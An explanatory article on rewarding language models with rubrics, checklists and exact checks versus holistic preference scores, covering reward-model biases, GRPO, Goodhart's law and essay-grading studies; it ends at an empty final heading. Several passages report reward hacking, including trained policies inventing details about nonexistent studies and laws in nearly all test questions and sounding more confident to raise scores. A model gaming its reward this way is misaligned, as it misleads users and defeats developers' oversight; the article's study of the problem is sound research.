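# Training AI on Checkable Criteria Instead of Overall Human Judgments

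## How a human preference becomes a training reward

Developers usually finish training a language model or an image generator by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is the *policy*. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but no such rules exist for a letter of condolence or a picture of a harbor at dusk. Most people can still say which of two attempts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first version of ChatGPT, uses many thousands of these choices to train a model that predicts one overall score for each output.

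The other route is to split quality into requirements and check them one at a time. A *criterion* is one stated requirement that an output meets or fails. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with weights. A *verifier* is anything that decides whether an output meets a criterion, such as a program, an object detector, or another language model. A *holistic judgment* is an overall verdict that a person or a model gives without such a list. How much of a holistic judgment a rubric can replace depends on the task and on who wrote the rubric.

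### One request, three scores

Suppose a person took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and asks whether it is safe to take two more. The policy produces two answers. Answer A curtly says no, and tells the person to wait at least four hours after the last dose and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Answer B opens with sympathy, recommends water and a dark room, says to leave four hours between doses, and suggests a cold-and-flu drink in the meantime. Many of these drinks contain paracetamol, so B is the worse advice.

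In a human comparison, an annotator reads both answers and picks one. A pharmacist would pick A, but someone who does not know what cold remedies contain could easily pick B, which is kinder and fuller. The training data would record only the choice, not the reason for it.

An exact check takes fewer resources. A program searches each answer for "four hours" or "4 hours" and returns 1 if it finds either phrase and 0 otherwise. Both answers get 1, so the check does not distinguish between them.

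A rubric could list the waiting time, the daily limit, advice for relief without drugs, and the absence of any second product containing paracetamol. With the weights below, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.45.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A *preference reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to give any output one overall score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small layer that produces a single number from the model's final internal state. The link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that an annotator picks B is

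P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))).

If the model currently gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.2, the difference is 1, and the formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose B. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose B, this loss is 0.31. If the annotator was the pharmacist and chose A, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction, raising r(A) and lowering r(B). OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on annotators' rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

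The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 100.2 and 101.2 would give the same 73%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. So a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a medical answer that scores 1.2. A more troublesome ambiguity is that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, which means the comparisons may not distinguish a feature that merely accompanies good answers from one that makes them good.

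Length is the best-known such feature. Annotators often prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding a correct solution does not make it wrong. It compared an incorrect solution with a concise correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased model would pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. The oldest model did not reliably score the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, but it often picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, penalized padding so heavily that a short incorrect solution could outscore a long correct one.

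The other biases in the same study matter more for the headache question. When a correct answer opened with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also took questions that each model got right and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then gave the highest score to agreement with the user in about 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models, though the average correlation was weak, around 0.1. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for Markdown structure and styling among the known biases, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds one tied to the number of paragraphs.

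The preference reward model is still useful because it picks up qualities that annotators can recognize but cannot put into words. However, it gives the developer only one number for each answer, which doesn't show whether the answer scored well because it was right or because it sounded sure.

### Exact checks, judges and rubrics

A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed rule, such as whether an answer matches the known solution to a mathematics problem or whether code passes a suite of tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned score, so developers can train against it for longer before the training goes wrong. But the rule needs a clear correct answer, and most medical questions, let alone essays, don't have one that a program could match.

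When no program can decide, developers often use a language model as the judge. Wolfe distinguishes three common set-ups. The judge may pick the better of two answers, grade a single answer on a scale (1 to 5, for example), or grade an answer with a reference answer alongside it. Developers use model judges mostly to save money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while a language model's verdict costs less than a cent. But model judges have biases. They may favor the first answer, the longer one, or one they wrote themselves, and they do poorly on questions they cannot answer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while model verdicts have little noise and a lot of bias. This matters for training because averaging over more verdicts removes noise but not bias.

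A rubric gives the judge smaller questions. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used for medicine and science, each prompt has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. For each criterion the judge returns a verdict c of 1 (met) or 0 (not met), each criterion has a weight w, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

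Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into four categories with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns the weight by staying clear of the error. Here is an invented rubric for the headache question with their weights:

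| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to wait at least four hours after the last dose | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests some relief without drugs | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending another product with paracetamol | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 2.9. Answer A earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, for a score of 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. Answer B earns 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, for a score of 1.3 / 2.9, or 0.45. The safer answer scores higher, and the developer can see why. But an answer that met every criterion except the first would score 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, and beat B without telling the person how long to wait. A weighted sum is only one way to combine verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single grade.

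As they point out, a verifiable reward is the simplest case of the same formula, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a program as the verifier. Exact checks and rubrics therefore lie on one scale. A developer who moves from exact checks toward rubrics gains coverage but loses certainty about each verdict.

### What training does with the score

Most of the work on rubrics and verifiable rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close relative. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and each gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the headache question earn 0.90, 0.45, 1.00 and 0.41. The average is 0.69, and the adjusted values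 are about +0.8, −0.9, +1.2 and −1.1. The update then makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely, each in proportion to its adjusted value, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. Because rewards are measured relative to the group average, adding the same constant to every answer's reward on a prompt has no effect. If every answer gets the same reward, as when all four pass an exact check, the adjusted values are all zero and the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from on that prompt.

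*Best-of-n selection* uses the reward scores without training the policy. The policy generates n outputs, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

Both procedures optimize for a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. For the headache question, a policy could satisfy the exact check by writing "two hours, four hours or six hours", or raise its score from a preference reward model by dropping every "perhaps". Lambert recounts an early experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

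Correcting one bias in a reward can introduce another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO against a preference reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token (word fragment) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Neither confidence nor accuracy had changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. That evidence has to come from the outputs of a model optimized against the corrected reward, because tests on a fixed set of answers can give the same results in both cases. Their argument applies to any single-number reward,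 including rubric scores and exact checks. Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to lower the risk of reward hacking by making the judge more reliable. That seems right, but a more reliable judge still doesn't assess qualities that the rubric omits.

### A short history

The rubric is older than machine learning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces it to educational measurement and adapts three levels of detail from that field: a single overall grade, a grade for each dimension, and yes/no questions.

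Developers began using written rules in the feedback for language models in 2022. DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow used them, in Lambert's summary, to make human judgments more accurate. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model make the comparisons instead. The model read a principle drawn at random from a written list and picked which of two answers followed it better. These choices replaced human comparisons in the usual procedure, so the principles shaped the reward but were never scored separately. Wolfe considers the method a forerunner of rubric rewards and says a practical reason to use it is that safety rules change often, and developers who rely on human comparisons have to revise or re-collect them each time.

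Verifiable rewards for mathematics and code became a regular stage of training between late 2024 and early 2025. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems was central to DeepSeek R1, released a few months later. Its last training stage still combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models, because users wanted more from it than correct answers to such problems.

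Rubrics written for individual prompts came into wide use in 2025, first for evaluation. HealthBench, for example, is a test set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. In the middle of that year, researchers began using such lists to compute rewards. Gunjal and colleagues reported better results in medicine and science than from training on a judge's direct grades, and others trained models on checklists drawn from the user's instructions. By September 2026, Lambert was describing rubric rewards as established for scientific reasoning and factuality, with newer uses in long-form writing and in "deep research", where a model searches many sources and compiles a report.

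## Deciding whether to split the judgment into parts

Splitting the judgment replaces one unreliable verdict on the whole output with more reliable verdicts on only some of its qualities. Even when a developer can write criteria for a task, whether training on them helps depends on five conditions: how noisy or biased the holistic judge is, how much of the output's quality the criteria cover, whether improving the covered qualities worsens the others, how hard the policy will be optimized, and how much each verdict costs.

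### A model with two parts

We can write the quality of an output as V = C + U, where C is the part that criteria can check and U is the *omitted qualities*, which people care about but no criterion checks. For the headache question, C might cover the waiting time and the daily limit, and U might cover whether the answer suits someone who is worried and in pain. Suppose first that C and U vary independently across the policy's outputs, each with variance 1, so that V has variance 2. An exact check gives C, and a holistic judge gives V plus random noise.

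The better score for choosing among outputs is the one that correlates more strongly with V. The exact check has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71. A judge whose noise has variance s² has a correlation of √(2 / (2 + s²)). The two are equal when s² = 2, when the judge's noise has the same variance as quality. If the judge is noisier than that, the developer does better using the check, even though the check ignores half of what matters.

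The budget matters because averaging several holistic verdicts reduces their noise. If the developer can afford two verdicts per output, with independent noise of variance 2 each, the correlation of their average with V rises to 0.82. With four, it rises to 0.89. Repeating the check gains nothing because it has no noise to average away. But if all the judges share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, and that bias varies across outputs with variance 2, even an enormous panel only reaches a correlation of 0.71. By Lambert's rule of thumb, model judges usually share such a bias.

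The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer uses the check to choose the best of 16 outputs, C therefore rises by 1.77 on average. U does not change on average, so V also rises by 1.77. Choosing with the judge whose noise variance is 2 gives the same gain, and choosing with a perfect judge would give 2.50.

Independence is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that C and U have a correlation of −0.5 and U has a standard deviation of 3. Each one-unit increase in C then comes with an average drop of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units in U, so V falls by half a unit on average. Choosing the best of 16 by C raises C by about 1.77 but lowers U by about 2.65, so V falls by about 0.88. Almost any unbiased holistic judge would do better. V has a variance of 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, and even a judge whose noise has six times that variance (42)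 would raise V by about 1.77.

Selecting by a check can still improve overall quality when the qualities it measures compete with those it omits. If ρ is the correlation between C and U, and σ is the standard deviation of U, then V changes by 1 + ρσ for each unit of C. With ρ = −0.5 and σ = 1, selecting by C would still raise V by 0.88. At the same ρ, selection lowers V once σ exceeds 2, because the loss in U is then larger than the gain in C.

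All these figures assume that C and U are jointly normal, the check is exact, the judge's noise is independent of quality, and the policy producing the outputs is fixed. Under those assumptions, stronger selection makes a gain or loss larger but never changes a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. In the bad case, choosing the output with the highest C out of 256 would raise C by about 2.8 and lower V by about 1.4.

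Real rewards can help at first and do harm later. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results on when this happens. The frequency of extreme values seems to matter most. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error in the score, harder selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, selection stops helping and eventually does damage, because the top-scoring output is then probably one that the verifier got badly wrong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and treats correlation as only a first check. It is more important to check whether the average quality of outputs above a given score falls as that score rises.

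| Condition | What to estimate | Favors criteria | Favors holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and bias of the judge | Agreement among judges, and between judges and experts | Judges disagree, or share a bias | Judges agree with each other and with experts |
| Coverage | How much of the variation in expert verdicts the checks explain | Most of it | Little of it |
| Competition | Whether omitted qualities get worse as check scores rise | They hold steady or improve | They get worse |
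| Optimization | Number of outputs to choose from, length of training, limits on drift | Heavy, with checks that are exact and nearly complete | Heavy, with important qualities omitted |
| Cost | Price of a full set of checks and of a good overall verdict | Checks are far cheaper | The budget allows several good overall verdicts |

### Experts against simple sums

The classic argument for splitting comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) compared experts' overall predictions with simple sums of the facts. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same people as graduate students. Dawes put each applicant's entrance exam score, undergraduate grade average and college's selectivity on a common scale and added them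 with equal weights. The sum correlated at 0.48 with the later faculty ratings. The committee's figure rests on just 23 students, but a larger comparison had a similar result. Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for the equal-weight sum and 0.51 for random weights with the right signs.

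Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for and how to code it, but are bad at combining the information. In the most telling case, a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival when combined by a regression. This supports using a rubric, where a judge decides each criterion and a formula adds up the results.

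Splitting a judgment can also separate questions of fact from questions of value. In 1974 Denver was arguing about which bullet its police should use, and both sides had brought in ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered and asked the experts only to rate bullets on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Similarly, the people who set a rubric's weights don't need to be able to verify its criteria.

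Dawes's claim covers cases where the judge and the formula work from the same codable inputs. In terms of V = C + U, neither has access to U, so the evidence is about how well each combines the inputs they share. It tells us little about how a judge who reads a whole essay compares with a rubric that covers part of it. The claim also requires that a higher value of each input predict a better outcome whatever the other inputs are, which is untrue of length or caution in an answer. The exact weights matter little only while the inputs are not negatively correlated (for uncorrelated X and Y, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80). Finally, the applicants did not rewrite their files to suit the formula, while a policy changes in response to its reward, so the argument is stronger for grading the outputs of a finished model than for training one.

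One of Dawes's findings supports using overall judgments. A linear model fitted to a judge's own verdicts usually predicts better than the judge, because it applies the judge's weighting consistently. In the Illinois study, this raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.50. A preference reward model is similar, though far from linear. It learns from thousands of inconsistent choices but always gives the same answer the same score. The fair comparison for a rubric is therefore a trained reward model, which is harder to beat than a single annotator.

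### Two ways to grade an essay

Essay grading is a closer match, because both methods start from the whole text. Teachers can score an essay holistically, with one overall verdict, or analytically, with separate verdicts on features such as structure and grammar. *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) compared the two methods on texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders. One group of trained raters applied 14 yes/no criteria, and another used a five-level overall scale. Raters agreed poorly on single criteria, with a median agreement of 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on vocabulary was so low that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. Adding up the 14 verdicts canceled much of the noise, and the total had a reliability of 0.73, roughly the same as the overall scale's 0.69. Both methods measured the same underlying ability.

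The model above therefore idealizes when it assumes an exact check for any criterion that a reader has to judge. Suppose a rubric and a holistic judge had the German reliabilities, with purely random errors, and the rubric covered only half of quality. The rubric's correlation with V would be about 0.60, well below the judge's correlation of about 0.83. The German methods performed about equally well because the 14 criteria covered nearly the same aspects of quality as the overall scale.

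Other studies favor analytic scoring or find no difference. *An empirical examination of the reliability of writing assessment* (2026), a Hungarian comparison, found higher agreement with an analytic rubric and attributed this to the rubric's detailed descriptions of performance. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to analytic or holistic grading, and agreement was 66% and 46% respectively. But the analytic group graded each of a student's four assignments as it came in before settling on a final grade, so the result supports splitting a judgment by pieces of work, not by criteria. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) found no significant difference between holistic and analytic scores for the same essays. Experienced assessors came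 closer to the final grade than inexperienced ones.

A shared rubric doesn't make individual graders consistent. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) reports on graders who received the same student program twice. Of the 22 who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades both times for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation. On average, the two grades differed most for correctness, the quality a test suite can best check. Splitting a judgment is likely to help most where a program can check one of the parts, and less where the same fallible grader just answers more questions.

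Even then, more questions may be worth asking if they are cheap. RAND, an American research organization, found that its best automated grader using a rubric did at least as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts, and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. But a judge that checks one criterion at a time must return 224 verdicts per prompt if there are 16 outputs and 14 criteria. At Lambert's price of under a cent each, those verdicts could cost about two dollars, as much as one or two human preferences.

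### Paying only for what can be measured

The older argument against splitting comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

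In the formal model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The best rate of pay for measured work is a fraction whose numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × (K₁₂ / K₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. The K terms describe the agent's cost of effort, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that one extra unit of measured effort displaces. The denominator grows with the noise in the measurement and with the agent's dislike of risk. If measured work is worth 1 per unit, unmeasured work is worth 3, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the numerator is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. V fell by 0.5 per unit of C in the bad case above for the same reason. If effort on one task makes the other easier, K₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more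 for measured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that in some jobs with a measured and an unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the agent does not mind risk. This requires that the agent can shift effort freely between the tasks, that the agent will do some work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the agent to move all effort away from the unmeasured one.

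Whether two qualities of a language model's answers compete has to be tested, because the model has no working day to divide between them. Under a length limit, a warning leaves less room for an explanation, but correct arithmetic doesn't make an answer less polite. The model is fairly similar to an employee who does some work without a bonus, because it has habits from earlier training and shows some tact without being rewarded for it. Whether a quality left out of the checkable criteria is essential depends on the task. An answer that misses a dangerous drug interaction may be worse than no answer, while a clumsily worded one is still some help. When the qualities compete and the omitted one is essential, the equivalent of paying a fixed wage is to leave the checkable criterion out of the reward.

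The same article describes milder remedies. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, or restrict what the agent may do where measurement is poor. Developers do something like splitting the jobs when they use exact checks for mathematics prompts and a preference reward model for open-ended ones. Penalizing drift from the starting model is similar to restricting the agent.

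Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the argument to AI and prove that an optimized system underinvests in every quality its evaluation leaves out. They model a trained system as putting weight λr + (1 − λ)w on a checked quality and (1 − λ)w on an unchecked one, where w is the quality's true value, r is the reward for it, and λ is how much the reward, rather than the designer's real aim, drives behavior. The proof depends on all qualities sharing a fixed budget of effort. They defend this assumption by pointing out that computation is finite, which is true but doesn't show that tact and arithmetic draw on the same budget.

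The theorem also measures underinvestment against an ideal allocation, so it doesn't establish whether training made the system worse. For example, suppose two equally valuable qualities each grow with the square root of effort, and training rewards only one of them, at its true value. With λ = 0.5, the system puts 80% of its effort into the rewarded quality, and total quality is 5% below the ideal. With λ = 0.9, the shortfall is 23%. Some shortfall is certain under these assumptions, but it can be small, and the system may still be much better than it was before training.

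Coverage is probably hardest to maintain for agents that use many tools. Wang and Huang count at least one quality per tool, plus one per pair for some share of the pairs, because one tool's output has to suit the next tool. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a developer who doubles the number of checks when the number of tools doubles will cover a smaller share of the qualities.

### When omissions become disastrous

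In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources. A machine maximizes a fixed reward based on only some of these attributes. They prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources to increase a rewarded one. The person's losses have no limit if, in addition, increasing any attribute far enough eventually takes away more value than it adds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system reward advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but omit diversity and the well-being of the community. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

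Training on a rubric departs from these assumptions in ways that mostly weaken the result. The theorem assumes that the reward keeps rising with more of each quality it mentions, but a yes/no criterion adds no further reward once an output meets it. A policy that reliably meets every criterion therefore has nothing more to gain by sacrificing other qualities. (A preference reward model may have no such stopping point.) The theorem also assumes that optimization runs to completion, whereas developers stop after a limited number of steps and usually penalize drift. How bad the omitted qualities can get depends on the task. Prose can only get so clumsy before it stops meeting the criteria, while a single piece of dangerous advice can do great harm.

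Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the omitted attributes stay constant, a suitable reward rises only when value does. A penalty on drift is a crude version of this, since it limits change in both checked and omitted qualities. Their other remedy is to keep changing the reward, so that the person always rewards the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources. The guarantee holds only if the machine takes small steps and never wastes resources. For a rubric, this suggests covering what matters most at the policy's current level and revising the list as the policy improves.

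*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from ordinary training by training small language models against preference reward models and using two stronger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward did not show up in the stronger models' scores. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The stronger models' scores leveled off rather than collapsing, which the paper attributes to the penalty on drift. The decline grew only in a run where that penalty was loosened.

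Neither of the training rewards verified facts, so these overall scores also omitted some qualities. The policies exploited some gaps more than others. One reward model favored confident specifics, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, novels or companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Deferring to a user's wrong suggestion also went unpenalized, but it earned no extra reward and did not become more common. This fits the two-part model better than the idea that every omitted quality must get worse. The qualities at risk are those that a policy can sacrifice to get more reward.

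Developers can sometimes see such a trade before training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small legal-reasoning experiment, the untrained model's answers were already slightly less likely to be correct when they scored higher on the rewarded measure. After training, scores were near 0.99 and almost all answers were wrong. Developers can make the same comparison for any planned reward by scoring a few hundred outputs of the starting policy with the checks, having experts judge the same outputs holistically, and seeing whether the experts' verdicts improve as the check scores rise, especially among the highest scores. If the verdicts get worse, the developer should not train on those checks alone. If they improve, that is weaker evidence in favor of the checks, because training moves the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the sample.

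## Writing criteria for open-ended answers, and what they gain

To check answers to open-ended requests, someone first has to write a list of criteria, and the useful criteria usually differ from prompt to prompt. Models trained on such lists usually follow instructions better than models trained on overall grades from the same judge. Their advantage over models trained with a good preference reward model is smaller, and it disappears on some benchmarks.

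### What makes a criterion usable

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, define a checklist as a series of yes/no questions about an answer. The answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every question. They want each question to be *natural* (the instruction implies it), *objective* (a judge or a program can settle it) and *atomic* (it covers one aspect of quality), and the list as a whole to be *comprehensive*. Objective and atomic questions are easier to check correctly, which matters because earlier work found that rewarding bad answers by mistake often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward good ones.

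Suppose a former tenant asks for a letter to a landlord who has kept a $900 deposit, and wants it polite, firm and under 200 words. A vague criterion would be "The letter is professional and makes a strong case." It joins two qualities, so a courteous but feeble letter gets neither a clear yes nor a clear no, and judges will disagree about what counts as strong. A developer could replace it with four questions:

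- Does the letter say that the landlord owes $900?
- Does it give a date by which the landlord should pay?
- Is it free of insults?
- Is it under 200 words?

A program can answer the last question, and most readers would agree on the other three. The question about the deadline is natural because the tenant asked for a firm letter. "Does the letter cite the state's deposit law?" would be just as easy to check but less natural, since many good letters cite no law, and a policy trained on it might start citing statutes in every letter. The four questions don't cover whether the landlord would take the letter seriously. Adding a question about that would make the list more comprehensive but less objective.

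*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that criteria should be informative and should not repeat one another. Under GRPO, a criterion has no effect if every answer to a prompt meets it, and a quality counts twice if two criteria check for it in different words. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that a poor rubric can make a reward model less accurate.

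### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the obvious people to write the criteria, but their time is expensive. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Experts have written similar collections for law and finance.

It takes less work to ask experts for a few judgments and turn their reasons into criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) describe doing this at the investment company Vanguard for a model that rewrites questions to help a search system find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. Their explanations became four weighted criteria for a model judge, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the question. The researchers compared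 the judge's scores with the experts' grades before using those scores in training.

The reward combined the rubric with a graded measure of how well the search had worked. Bansal and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing it with a pass/fail check. If each rewrite passes with probability p, all G rewrites in a group get the same reward with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this happens in 43% of groups, and GRPO learns nothing from them. In their data, rewards differed within 44% of groups under the combined reward and 6.5% under a pass/fail reward. A holistic grade from 1 to 10 also takes many values, so this is an advantage over pass/fail checks only. Search results improved by up to 6% on a measure of whether the right documents appeared in the top three. The method also relies on one short list of criteria suiting every prompt, which is realistic for rewriting search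 queries but not for a general assistant.

For varied prompts, the simplest method is to give a language model the instruction and ask for a checklist, which Viswanathan and colleagues call the direct method. Its weakness is that the checklist may only repeat the instruction, so it would contain little for a request such as "write a poem about my grandmother." Chen and colleagues describe work that traces weak rubrics to the open-ended requests themselves and recommends designing the request and the rubric together.

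Viswanathan and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which starts from answers. Four models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters answered each instruction, so the answers varied in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways in which such answers could fail, phrased them as yes/no requirements, and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. When the researchers graded lists for 50 instructions by hand, the failure-based lists scored higher than the direct lists for atomicity (90 against 68) and comprehensiveness (82 against 74), but one point lower for naturalness. The researchers preferred the failure-based list 56% of the time and the direct list 38%. GPT-4o, grading lists for 500 instructions, also rated the failure-based lists better overall but less comprehensive (65 against 69), so it is unclear whether they cover more.

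Seeing the answers seems to help a judge choose relevant criteria. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge first lists how two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for that pair, guided by a general set of principles. This method scored 90.7% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge prefers the better answer, compared with 86.2% when the judge wrote the criteria from the request alone.

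Criteria can also come from existing human comparisons. OpenRubrics shows a language model the preferred and the rejected answer and asks it for criteria that separate them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons to train two models in a system called Rubric-ARM. One model writes a rubric from the prompt. The other, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, and predicts which answer the annotator preferred. A correct prediction earns a reward of 1. Nobody labels the rubrics, and a rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to the annotator's choice. Training alternates between the two models, keeping one fixed while it improves the other. It starts with the judge because a weak judge gives the rubric writer noisy feedback. Reversing the order lowered average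 accuracy on a set of judging benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%.

On the same benchmarks, the OpenRubrics models averaged 70.1%, while a model of the same size that was only prompted to write and apply rubrics averaged 58.9%. In one test case, the user describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One judge without a rubric failed to choose an answer, and another chose one about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the answer to address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

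Rubrics do not help a judge on every kind of task, though. In the same study, giving an off-the-shelf judge generated rubrics raised its average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6% to 79.6%. Criteria inferred from preferences can also inherit the annotators' biases. If annotators favor long answers, a criterion requiring thorough detail will predict their choices well.

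Most of these methods produce criteria that separate bad answers from decent ones, so nearly all of a competent policy's answers pass. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization depends mainly on errors among the highest-scoring answers, where the reward has to distinguish excellent answers from great ones. It proposes collecting strong and varied answers, including some from better models, and refining the rubric until it separates them. The results on Goodhart's law support the same conclusion. If only one of two good drafts of the landlord letter tells the landlord how to pay, that could become a new criterion. Developers can also revise a rubric during training as the policy changes.

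### Training on 130,000 checklists

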